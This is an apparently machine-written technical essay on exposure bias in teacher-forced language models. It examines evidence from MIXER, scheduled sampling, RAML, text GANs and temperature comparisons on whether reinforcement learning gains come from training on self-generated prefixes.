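# Exposure bias as a reason for reinforcement learning after teacher-forced training

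## Teacher forcing, exposure bias and the claim made for refinement

A language model takes a stretch of text, called the prefix, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it on text that people wrote, and at each position it learns to predict the next token from the text before it. In use, the model samples a token, appends it to the prefix and predicts again, so it is soon continuing mostly its own output. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use, together with any harm it causes, exposure bias. Ranzato and colleagues coined the term in 2015, in the paper that introduced the training method MIXER. Since then, exposure bias has been a standard explanation for why a later stage of training, usually reinforcement learning, improves a model. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the later stage also changes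 several other things.

### How a model writes and how it learns

A model with parameters θ gives an output y of T tokens, after a prompt x, the probability

$$\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1}),$$

in which each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the output tokens before it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the training that follows pretraining, read this product as a series of decisions. The prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, the rule that gives each action its probability in each state. What makes the reading useful is that every action becomes part of the next state, so one odd token alters every prefix after it.

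Teacher forcing cuts that chain during training. If y* is the true text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TF}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t}).$$

The subscript "<t" stands for all the tokens before position t, and each term is small when the model gave the true token a high probability. The star on the prefix means that the model predicts from the true preceding text, whatever it would have written itself. This makes training efficient, because the whole text is available at once and the computer can process all positions in parallel. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) point out in *Controllable AI* that using the true prefix also keeps gradients from exploding or vanishing. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both use this loss, and SFT continues the same kind of training on example answers.

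Suppose a model is being trained on the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland," and after "The capital of Australia is" it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3. The loss at this position is −log 0.6, about 0.51. The update makes "Canberra" slightly more likely, and the next prediction starts from "The capital of Australia is Canberra" whatever the model predicted. When the model is used to generate text, it writes "Sydney" about three times in ten and must then continue from "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which lies". "Inland" would now be false, while "on the coast" would be true of Sydney but wouldn't correct the mistake. A careful writer would stop and correct the name, but the training sentence contains no example of that.

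Other training text may well include people writing that Sydney is Australia's capital and others correcting them, so how much harm the mismatch between training and generation does is an empirical question. Amo Alonso and Pavone, who work from a control engineering background, compare the mismatch to a known problem in that field. A model of a machine fitted to data collected without feedback can look accurate on those data and still be arbitrarily poor once feedback drives the machine. They liken teacher forcing to fitting without feedback and generation to running with it.

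Exposure bias requires a model that is imperfect and also performs worse on the prefixes its imperfections produce. A model that gets 1% of tokens wrong, independently of everything before them, writes 100 tokens without a mistake about 37% of the time and 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. Its long outputs nearly always contain an error, but this is not exposure bias, because no error makes a later one more likely. Errors compound only if the error rate rises along the output. A model that matched the distribution of its training text exactly would have no mismatch between training and generation, because its own prefixes would be distributed just as the true ones are.

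### The refinement stage

Refinement trains the model on text it generates itself. The training program draws a prompt, samples one or more complete outputs (rollouts) from the current model, scores each one, and changes the parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more probable. It then repeats the process with the updated model. The scorer varies. In translation it may be a metric such as BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Adversarial training uses a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish generated text from real text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, trained on human judgements to score whole answers. Work on mathematics or programming often uses a program that checks the final answer.

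No gradient passes through the act of sampling a token, so the program cannot simply differentiate the score. Policy-gradient methods use this expression instead:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\,r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here J is the expected reward, r(x, y) is the reward of one rollout, and each gradient inside the sum is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more probable. The stars in the teacher-forcing loss are gone because y is now sampled from the model being trained, so every prefix in the sum is one the model wrote. If it wrote "Sydney", every later term has "Sydney" in its prefix. The argument that refinement cures exposure bias depends on this change from reference prefixes to the model's own.

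The reward is the other new element, and it is coarse, because one number multiplies every token of the rollout. In practice, programs subtract a baseline from it. GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, samples a group of rollouts for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread. Suppose four rollouts complete the sentence about Australia, three with "Canberra" and one with "Sydney", and a checker gives 1 for the right city and 0 for the wrong one. The average is 0.75, so before the division the weights are +0.25 for each good rollout and −0.75 for the bad one. The update lowers the probability of "Sydney" and of every token that followed it, whether or not those tokens were sensible.

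In this example, the useful lesson is which token to write after "The capital of Australia is". That prefix contains no mistake, and teacher forcing covered it too. The model can earn more reward by writing "Sydney" less often without getting any better at continuing after "Sydney". It would learn to recover only from a rollout in which it wrote the wrong city, corrected itself and still earned the reward.

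Learning is on-policy when the updates use fresh rollouts of the current model, and off-policy when they use anything else, such as human demonstrations or another model's answers. Zhao and colleagues also count rollouts from an earlier version of the same model as off-policy. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares learning from a stronger model's text to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come in positions that a novice rarely reaches.

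Most reinforcement learning changes both the source of the prefixes and the training signal. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both differences: SFT trains on expert answers, while reinforcement learning is driven by reward and learns from the model's own generations. But scheduled sampling, an older technique, changes only the prefixes, gradually replacing true tokens with tokens from the model. *COMO* (2026), a paper on reading diagrams of molecules, notes that this narrows the gap between training and use but keeps the token-by-token loss. If the prefixes were the only problem, such a method should deliver much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without any reward.

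### Four statements inside one claim

To say that refinement helps because it removes exposure bias is to assert four things:

1. Self-written prefixes make the model's predictions worse than true prefixes do.
2. The harm compounds, so that the error rate rises with the length of the output.
3. Refinement removes the harm.
4. The removal is what produces the gain.

The fourth is a causal claim, and evidence for the other three does not establish it. Refinement may well reduce the harm from self-written prefixes, but the improvement people notice could still have another cause.

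One possible explanation for the gain from reinforcement learning is the change of objective. Teacher forcing trains a model to predict the right token at each position, whereas users and benchmarks judge the whole output. *CoRoVA* (2025), on code completion, gives the usual account that teacher forcing leads to exposure bias and accumulating errors. It adds that metrics such as exact match are not differentiable, and that reinforcement learning mitigates both problems. This is a fair description of the method, but it gives two explanations for a single gain. A model trained directly on the metric used to evaluate it would be expected to score better even if exposure bias had never affected its output.

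Refinement can also supply information that the training text lacked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, justifies reinforcement learning on the grounds that answers written by people often leave out the steps of reflection and verification, a reason unrelated to prefixes. A model that finds such steps by trial has something new to learn from. An answer checker also adds information by marking which of the model's attempts succeeded.

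Reinforcement learning can also change the shape of the distribution. Zhao and colleagues distinguish training that brings new behaviour within practical reach from training that only moves probability among behaviours the model already produced, and they judge that on-policy reinforcement learning often does the latter. Moving probability towards outputs that were already likely is called sharpening, and it raises typical quality while reducing variety. Raising the probability of "Canberra" from 0.6 to 0.95 is an example, and it happens at a true prefix. Sharpening also complicates the measurement of exposure bias, because a model that produces fewer wrong tokens has fewer wrong prefixes to continue from. A fall in exposure bias may therefore be a result of the improvement rather than its cause.

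*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves this separation for models that predict the future states of an environment so that a planner can choose actions. It splits their prediction error into error on states that resemble the training data, which is where exposure bias lies, and error on states that don't. Training on the model's own rollouts reduces only the first kind. An earlier theorem in the paper shows that planning success depends only on the second kind, so the training improves prediction but not control. The result relies on that earlier theorem, and applying it to text would need further argument. It does show that statement 3 can be true while statement 4 is false.

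### Recent versions of the claim

Recent papers still make this claim. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write that students trained on a teacher's fixed text never encounter their own errors, so prediction errors compound in use. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, argue that no model fits its data perfectly, so small errors push the prefix off course and the deviation grows with length. They add that because every prefix in SFT comes from an expert, the training signal implies that all preceding steps are correct. On their account, a model that has drifted therefore builds on its flawed context, because it "never learns to recover from failure".

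The position paper proposes weighting the tokens in SFT unequally, rather than simply using reinforcement learning. Tokens that repair a mistake would get more weight, and some that the model should unlearn would get negative weight, which brings SFT closer to reinforcement learning. The paper supports its diagnosis with other people's results and with bounds from imitation learning, the study of learners that copy an expert. These bounds limit how bad the errors can get, but they don't measure how bad the errors of any particular language model are.

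*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) ties the claim to a more concrete failure. A user asks a question in Thai or Korean, the system retrieves documents in English, and the model drifts into English as it answers. One early English token makes further English more likely, so a self-written prefix should hurt here, and SFT offers no guidance once the model has left the reference answer. The proposed method has a small student model write the answers. It rewards them for being in the user's language, overlapping with the reference answer and being correct. It also trains the student to move closer to a larger teacher's next-token probabilities at every prefix the student reaches. The combination achieved the best overall score on three benchmarks.

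In the paper's own comparison, however, reinforcement learning with the reward alone also trained on the student's prefixes, yet in some settings it lost up to about 27 percentage points of language consistency, falling below the model it started from. Training on self-written prefixes was evidently not sufficient, and the teacher's training signal on those prefixes mattered too.

The most careful measurements among these recent papers concern stock-market orders, not text. In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026) used a model trained by teacher forcing on order messages for Google's stock, with each message encoded as 26 tokens. They had it generate 500 messages at a time and measured how far the distribution of generated tokens diverged from the real one at each position. The divergence grew 3.1-fold between the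 first 25 messages and the last 25. After adversarial refinement, it grew 2.3-fold, and error on a benchmark of market statistics fell by 17.6%. Further teacher-forced training with the same amount of compute produced neither improvement.

This is decent evidence for statement 3, and it rules out extra training as the explanation. It is weaker evidence for statements 1 and 2 than it looks, because a model that is slightly off at every step will drift away from the data even if unfamiliar prefixes make no step worse. A growing divergence therefore doesn't show whether unfamiliar prefixes are making the steps worse.

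A second arm of the experiment bears on statement 4. The main method tried small random changes to the model's weights and moved towards those that scored well. When Bismuth and colleagues replaced it with GRPO and kept the same discriminator, the benchmark error fell by 16.0%, nearly as much as under the main method, and divergence from real trading grew even more slowly. However, the GRPO model's divergence was 75% higher than the original model's in the first 25 messages and only 1.0% lower by the end of the rollout, so its slower growth can hardly account for the benchmark gain.

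## MIXER: the first reinforcement-learning stage built to remove exposure bias

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015), the paper that named exposure bias, gave two reasons for reinforcement learning. The first is the mismatch in prefixes between training and generation. The second is that the training loss scores one word at a time, while researchers judge the finished text by a metric such as BLEU or ROUGE. The paper's method, MIXER, addresses both problems, so its success alone can't show which of them mattered. It helps that the paper also includes methods that address only the first problem, and a test in which the reward and the metric differ.

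The team at Facebook AI Research used small recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a running summary of what came before. The networks wrote headlines from the first sentences of news stories, translated subtitles of TED talks from German into English, and captioned photographs. Headlines averaged about 10 words and the English subtitles 17.5, which leaves little room for errors to accumulate. Ranzato and colleagues assumed that errors accumulate and did not measure how the error rate changed from the start of an output to its end.

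### From teacher forcing to REINFORCE, a few words at a time

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, did not converge in a reasonable time on its own. With a vocabulary of around 10,000 words, an untrained model almost never produces a sentence that earns a useful reward. MIXER therefore starts with ordinary teacher forcing for 20 or 25 passes through the data.

In the next phase, the model receives the true text for the first 13 words of a 15-word headline, trains on them with the teacher-forced loss, and writes the last two words itself. The reward is the result's score against the reference headline. A simple linear predictor supplies the baseline by estimating the expected reward from the network's internal state. After five passes through the data, the model writes the last four words, then the last six, and so on until it writes the whole headline and the teacher-forced loss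 is no longer used. For translation, each step adds three words instead of two.

This schedule gives the model a competent starting point and gradually introduces prefixes that the model generated itself. It may not be essential. The gradual lengthening gave little or no benefit in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016), which starts from a teacher-forced model and uses a different baseline for the reward.

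### Scheduled sampling and its misaligned targets

A few months before MIXER, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to remove exposure bias without using a reward. At each position during training, their method adds the true previous word to the prefix with probability ε and a word from the model otherwise. This probability starts high and falls as training proceeds. Ranzato and colleagues call the method Data as Demonstrator (DAD), after an earlier algorithm built on the same idea.

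The model must still predict the word that the training text has at that position, whatever the prefix. Ranzato and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has left out "long" and written "I took a walk", the target for the fifth word is still "walk", so the update makes the model more likely to write "walk" twice.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that the fault is built into the objective. He considered texts of two words and asked what a model would learn from unlimited data. Write P for the true distribution and Q for the model's. Once the model has the right frequencies for the first word, the loss is lowest when

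$$Q(x_2\mid x_1)=\epsilon\,P(x_2\mid x_1)+(1-\epsilon)\,P(x_2).$$

The second term does not depend on the first word. Suppose the data consist of "New York" and "Los Angeles" in equal numbers. A model trained with teacher forcing would learn that "York" always follows "New". Under scheduled sampling, the best model follows "New" with "Angeles" a quarter of the time when ε is 0.5, and half the time when ε is zero. Statisticians call such a method inconsistent because it would not recover the true distribution even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling makes models robust by training them to use their position in the sequence and not the words they have already written.

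One result from Bengio and colleagues fits that suspicion well. In speech recognition, their model labelled short slices of audio, and neighbouring slices usually share a label. The teacher-forced model got 15.0% of labels wrong when it saw the true previous label and 46.0% when it saw its own. The two figures come from different data splits, but a gap that wide is good evidence that relying on its own labels made the model less accurate. A model fed only its own previous labels during training had error rates of 34.6% and 35.8%, which almost closed the gap. Bengio and colleagues explain that the teacher-forced model relied on the previous labels and made too little use of the audio, whereas the other model "effectively ignores its own predictions". That works when the audio carries most of the information. In captioning, where each word depends heavily on the last, training only on the model's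 own words cut BLEU from 28.8 to 11.2.

The same trade-off appears in *S²LMR* (2026), which describes a system that retrieves passages from a long document in several steps, each depending on the passages already chosen. Training on predicted choices worked about as well as teacher forcing on documents of the training length, but performance fell faster as documents grew longer, and the designers kept teacher forcing.

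### How much the model's own words achieve without a reward

Scheduled sampling keeps the word-level loss, so comparing it with MIXER should separate the effects of exposure bias from those of the loss. Ranzato and colleagues also tried E2E, another method with a word-level loss, which feeds the network a weighted blend of its most probable words at the previous step and lets gradients pass through the blend. The scores are ROUGE-2 for headlines and BLEU for the other tasks, and the model always chooses its most probable next word when generating text.

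| Task | Teacher forcing | DAD | E2E | MIXER | DAD's share of MIXER's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 | none |
| Translation | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 | about 80% |
| Captions | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 | about a quarter |

At face value, training on prefixes the model wrote itself accounts for most of the gain in translation, a little of it in captioning and none in headline writing. The rest would come from the reward.

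But DAD is an imperfect control. Its misaligned targets do harm of their own, so a poor score may hide a real benefit from the model-generated prefixes. A good score may also have nothing to do with the model's mistakes, since wrong words in the prefix are a kind of noise, and noise often stops a network from memorising a small dataset. Bengio and colleagues checked this on captions by inserting words drawn at random from the dictionary. This raised BLEU from 28.8 to 29.2, while inserting the model's own words raised it to 30.6, so random words were enough to produce roughly a fifth of the gain. On a parsing task with only 40,000 examples, they called it "unclear" whether scheduled sampling had reduced overfitting or the mismatch between training and generation.

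E2E casts some doubt on the 80% figure for translation. It also exposes the model to its own predictions, but it gained only 0.03 points, compared with 2.38 for DAD. However, E2E feeds the model a blend of several words, which the model never receives in use, so this isn't a clean test either.

DAD's failure on headlines did not recur in a later comparison. Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, trained each method five times on data from the same two text sources. On headlines, teacher forcing averaged 16.39 ROUGE-2, scheduled sampling 16.79 and reinforcement learning 16.84. In translation, the averages were 31.99, 32.13 and 32.23 BLEU. Scheduled sampling achieved most of reinforcement learning's gain on both tasks, but the gains were now under half a point, and in translation hardly larger than the variation between runs. The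 amount of sampling also matters. In *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), sampling at a uniform rate added 0.38 BLEU, while sampling at every position lowered the score by 0.58.

### Changing the reward while keeping the model's own words

Huszár attributed the poor samples to the training loss rather than to the prefixes. The teacher-forced loss penalizes a model severely for giving almost no probability to text that people do write, but only mildly for giving some to text that nobody would. A model that can't fit the data exactly will therefore spread its probability too widely, and some of its samples will be nonsense. Someone reading those samples will readily notice the nonsense but can easily overlook a missing variety of good text. On this account, the outputs would disappoint even if the model handled its own prefixes perfectly, because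 training and evaluation reward different things. Huszár recommended a form of adversarial training as a practical way to bring the two closer.

Researchers can test this rival explanation directly with MIXER by changing the reward while the model still generates its own prefixes. Ranzato and colleagues trained one headline-generation model on ROUGE-2 and another on BLEU, then scored each model on both metrics.

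| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 8.16 | 13.01 |
| MIXER, rewarded for ROUGE-2 | 5.80 | 16.22 |
| MIXER, rewarded for BLEU | 9.32 | 15.1 |

The model rewarded for ROUGE-2 trained on its own output as much as the model rewarded for BLEU, yet it scored well below teacher forcing on BLEU. If exposure bias had been the main limit on headline quality, removing it should have raised the score on either metric, but which score improved evidently depended on the reward.

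The ROUGE-2 scores fit the exposure-bias explanation better. Rewarding the model for BLEU raised its ROUGE-2 score by 2.1 points, compared with 3.2 points for training directly on ROUGE-2. This would make sense if practice with its own prefixes had improved the model's output in general. But both metrics count word sequences shared with the reference, so this overlap may also explain some of the gain.

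The lopsided result probably reflects how the metrics treat extra words. ROUGE-2 in this paper is the share of the reference's word pairs that appear in the output, so extra words don't lower it. BLEU is the share of the output's word sequences that appear in the reference, with a penalty for brevity, so padding lowers the score. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) reports that training with ROUGE-2 as the reward produced summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length. Such padding would lower BLEU, which is consistent with the drop in the headline model's score.

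*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* ran a larger version of the test, with four metrics. A model rewarded for METEOR improved on METEOR but fell below teacher forcing on the other three. Models rewarded for CIDEr, BLEU or ROUGE-L each improved on all four. Reinforcement learning therefore often brings improvement across metrics, but a badly chosen reward can cancel this benefit. The starting model had already trained with scheduled sampling, which drew up to a quarter of its input words from its own predictions. Reinforcement learning still raised CIDEr from 90.9 to 106.3, a gain that this amount of training on its own words had not produced.

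Human judges also noticed the reward's influence. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* compares teacher forcing with reinforcement learning that uses ROUGE-L as the reward, on longer news summaries averaging 53 tokens. Reinforcement learning raised ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap, from 38.30 to 41.16, but readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10. The most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences towards the end. Compounding errors would also appear there, but this model had trained on complete outputs of its own, whereas only about a quarter of the more readable teacher-forced model's input words had come from its own predictions. Combining the two losses gave a ROUGE-1 of 39.87 and a readability of 7.04, both higher than with teacher forcing.

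### Keeping the metric and dropping the model's own words

The opposite control is a method called RAML, which Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*. It takes the reference text y\* and draws an altered version y with probability proportional to

$$\exp\{r(y,y^*)/\tau\},$$

where r measures how close the two are and τ sets how far the alterations may stray. The model then learns the altered text by teacher forcing. The metric shapes the training, but the model never writes a word of it.

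*From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) compares RAML with an actor-critic method, a form of reinforcement learning in which a second network estimates the value of each word. On MIXER's translation data, with nine runs per method, teacher forcing averaged 27.01 BLEU and RAML 27.74, while the actor-critic runs fell between 27.97 and 28.10. RAML achieved about 70% of the actor-critic gain without training on prefixes the model wrote itself. It did less well in captioning, where its best run reached 30.17, compared with averages of 29.54 for teacher forcing and 30.90 for actor-critic.

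In translation, one control suggests that prefixes explain about 80% of the gain, and the other suggests that the metric explains about 70%. These shares come from different experiments, but they probably overlap, since they total more than 100%. The most likely shared factor is noise. RAML's altered texts contain wrong words, so it also trains on damaged prefixes, although the damage doesn't come from the model's own errors. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (2016) reports a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where methods that trained on generated words made slower progress on the training data but better progress on held-out data, as a method that reduces overfitting would.

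### A gain that shrank as the baseline improved

The same 2016 paper includes a rerun of MIXER's translation experiment with a stronger teacher-forced model. When the models took the most probable word each time, teacher forcing scored 19.33 and REINFORCE 20.92. With beam search, which keeps several partial translations as it goes and picks the best at the end, the scores were 21.46 and 21.35. Beam search thus removed REINFORCE's advantage without any further training. This suggests that REINFORCE had mostly made good translations easier to find, as sharpening would. It doesn't rule out exposure bias, since beam search may also steer a model away from prefixes it handles badly.

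Better teacher forcing narrowed the gap further. In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), Edunov, Ott and colleagues, including Ranzato, reached 31.78 BLEU with teacher forcing on a similar version of the same data, 14 points above the 2015 baseline. Label smoothing, which discourages a model from putting all its confidence in one word, raised the score to 32.23. The best result, 32.84, came from minimum risk training, a relative of REINFORCE that lowers the expected error over a set of candidate translations. Label smoothing therefore achieved over two fifths of the gain from 31.78 to 32.84 without changing the prefixes or the metric used in training.

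## Text GANs against a teacher-forced model with a lower temperature

MIXER needed a metric such as BLEU to compare each output with a reference text. A poem or a line of conversation has no single correct version, so much writing has no suitable metric. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which had already produced realistic images, offered a way to learn the reward from examples. From 2016, researchers built GANs for text, many of them to remedy exposure bias.

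### A discriminator's score as the reward

A GAN trains a generator, which produces samples, alongside a discriminator, which scores how realistic they are. With images, the generator can follow the discriminator's gradient to make each pixel slightly more realistic. No gradient passes back through sampled words, so *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used the discriminator's score as the reward in a policy-gradient method.

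Their stated motive was exposure bias. They argued that the mismatch between training and generation accumulates as a sequence grows, and that scheduled sampling can't solve it because, as Huszár had shown, the method is inconsistent. They proposed to avoid the mismatch by rewarding complete sequences that the model had generated.

SeqGAN begins with ordinary teacher forcing. The generator then writes sentences, and the discriminator trains on these and on real ones to estimate the probability that a sentence is real. Training then alternates between the two networks. To reward a single word, SeqGAN keeps the sentence up to and including that word, has the generator complete it several times, and averages the discriminator's scores for the completions. A word that tends to lead to unconvincing sentences therefore gets a low reward, even if it seemed fine when it was generated.

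The main test used an artificial language. A recurrent network with random weights, called the oracle, generated 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens each. The oracle also assigns a probability to any sequence, so Yu and colleagues could score each model by how improbable its samples were under the oracle. Lower scores are better. Teacher forcing scored 9.038, scheduled sampling 8.985, policy gradient with BLEU as the reward 8.946, and SeqGAN 8.736. In a second test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged whether a person or a machine had written each of 60 poems. They attributed 54% of SeqGAN's poems to people, compared with 42% for teacher forcing and 60% for real poems.

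The oracle scores don't fit the exposure-bias explanation well, because the model rewarded for BLEU also trained on its own complete sequences but achieved less than a third of SeqGAN's gain. A more serious problem with the measure is that a model could get an excellent score by repeating one highly probable sequence.

### Temperature as a rival explanation

A much simpler change also makes samples more probable and less varied. Before it chooses a token, a language model computes a number $z_i$ for each token i in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

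$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

The temperature τ is normally 1. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6, "Sydney" 0.3 and "Melbourne" 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Raising it to 2 takes square roots before rescaling, which gives 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "Canberra" approaches 1. The user can set the temperature when generating text, without further training.

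If adversarial training mainly concentrates probability on likely words, it should look like an improvement on any measure that ignores variety. A fair comparison would then lower the teacher-forced model's temperature, which also concentrates probability on likely words.

### Comparing quality at equal diversity

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) made that comparison, starting with published scores on the oracle test, where lower is better. SeqGAN had scored 8.74, and its successors RankGAN, LeakGAN and IRL had scored 8.25, 7.04 and 6.91. The paper's own teacher-forced model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1, worse than SeqGAN's original baseline. At 0.4 it scored 5.50, better than every GAN. At 0.001 it scored 4.58 while repeating a single sequence, so the measure means little by itself.

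Caccia and colleagues therefore measured diversity as well. For the artificial language, they used the probability that each model gave to unseen sequences from the oracle, which falls sharply if a model has stopped producing some kinds of sequence. For real text, they used two pairs of measures:

- BLEU against real sentences measures quality, while Self-BLEU compares generated sentences with one another. A high Self-BLEU means that the model repeats itself.
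- The language model score is the probability of the generated text under a model trained on real text. For the reverse score, a new model trains on the generated text and then predicts real text, which it does badly if the samples lacked variety or quality.

The real text came mainly from EMNLP2017 News, a collection of news sentences, though some further results used image captions. This table gives the scores for sequences of up to five words. The teacher-forced model ran at a temperature of 0.8 on the news data.

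| Model | News BLEU (higher is better) | News Self-BLEU (lower is better) | Captions BLEU | Captions Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Teacher forcing | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

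On captions, teacher forcing matched or beat every GAN in quality and produced the most varied text. On news, it beat LeakGAN and TextGAN in both quality and variety. SeqGAN, MaliGAN and RankGAN produced much worse sentences than the teacher-forced model but with less repetition, so a comparison at a single temperature can't show which method is better.

Caccia and colleagues solved this by sampling from each model at many temperatures and plotting quality against diversity, which gives a curve for each model instead of a point. One model is clearly better if it produces higher quality at every level of diversity. They built their own GAN from SeqGAN and the most useful later additions, and tried 300 configurations of it on each dataset. For the teacher-forced model, they used the same code with adversarial training switched off and ran only a sixth as many trials.

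Teacher forcing did better than every GAN trained by reinforcement learning across the whole range, on both the artificial language and news, with both pairs of measures. It also beat FM-GAN, which passes gradients directly from the discriminator to the generator. Cooperative training, a related method with an objective closer to that of teacher forcing, matched teacher forcing on the artificial language but did worse on real text.

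Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, tuned each method with up to 100 trials and retrained the best version seven times. They also found that a conventional language model did at least as well as every GAN, and that adversarial training consistently made results worse. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2019) shows how the earlier impression of progress could arise. On captions, RankGAN had a higher five-word BLEU than teacher forcing (0.376 against 0.334), but its samples were less diverse (Self-BLEU of 0.402 against 0.268) and almost twice as far from real text on a measure of overall distance.

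### Consequences for the exposure-bias claim

At equal diversity, the GANs tested wrote worse text than a model trained entirely by teacher forcing. They had seemed better because comparisons either ignored diversity or left the teacher-forced model at its default temperature. These results refute the claim that the GANs wrote better text because they had fixed exposure bias.

The adversarial stage seems instead to have sharpened the model that teacher forcing produced. The variety of the generator's output fell steeply as soon as this stage began, much like the sharpening that researchers later studied in reinforcement learning for translation. The best GANs in the search also had long teacher-forced pretraining and the smallest learning rate, so they had probably changed little after it.

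Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias was "less of an issue" than the difficulty of training a GAN on text, but they didn't measure either problem separately. A GAN might reduce exposure bias but lose more from noisy gradients than it gains. In that case, a better-optimised adversarial method could still outperform the teacher-forced model.

Lowering the temperature may also reduce exposure bias, since the model samples fewer wrong tokens and so continues from fewer bad prefixes. Caccia and colleagues justify it by noting that one stray token can spoil a whole sequence. The temperature sweep shows that adversarial training is unnecessary for this benefit, but it can't show that bad prefixes are harmless. It also provides little evidence about long outputs, because the dataset for the news task, which the paper calls long-text generation, limits sentences to 50 tokens.

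### A GAN without teacher forcing

If staying close to the teacher-forced solution was holding GANs back, training without teacher forcing could help. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) introduced ScratchGAN, which is trained this way. Its discriminator scores every token as the sentence grows, so the generator gets useful rewards even when its sentences are easy to recognise as fake. Very large batches average out much of the noise in the policy gradient, and regularisation stops the discriminator from memorising the training text.

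ScratchGAN, which was trained to continue only its own prefixes, performed about as well as teacher forcing. If exposure bias were the main limit on quality, it should have done clearly better. It scored slightly better on a measure that compares the overall meaning of generated and real sentences, but worse on local consistency, and the language model scores suggested less variety.

ScratchGAN scored 154 on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, against 42 for teacher forcing. The test favours teacher forcing because teacher forcing minimises perplexity, and because the test supplies true prefixes, which ScratchGAN had never continued in training. The even result elsewhere is better evidence, though harder optimisation could still have offset a benefit from training on self-written prefixes. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tests ScratchGAN and RankGAN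 more directly by swapping the prefixes.

### Cautious sampling and the discriminator's blind spot

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *ColdGANs*, asked how much of a discriminator's success comes from exposure bias. They trained one discriminator on text that a model had written freely, and another on text in which the model added only the next token to a true prefix. The two were equally accurate at the start, but the first did better than the second as the text grew longer, which Scialom and colleagues took as a possible sign of accumulating errors. But the second also remained fairly accurate, even though its text had no model-written prefix, so they concluded that other factors were involved.

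Even the widening gap is weak evidence that errors compound. A longer freely written passage gives the discriminator more machine-written tokens to judge by, so the gap could widen at a constant error rate.

Another factor was that the discriminator was reliable only on text like its training samples. Scialom and colleagues trained a discriminator on summaries sampled at a temperature of 1, then tested it on summaries made by always choosing the most probable word. It gave these an average probability of 0.76 of being human, almost the same as the 0.79 it gave to human summaries. A generator can therefore get high rewards by moving towards its own most likely outputs, without writing any better.

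ColdGANs sample at a low temperature during training so that the discriminator specializes in the outputs that matter most in use. They correct for the lower temperature by weighting each sample by its probability under ordinary sampling divided by its probability under low-temperature sampling. Scialom and colleagues tested this on T5-small, a pretrained model with 60 million parameters.

| Training | Questions, BLEU-4 | Summaries, ROUGE-L |
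|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 19.65 | 40.37 |
| GAN, temperature 1 | 18.84 | 36.42 |
| ColdGAN, temperature 0.2 | 20.23 | 40.74 |

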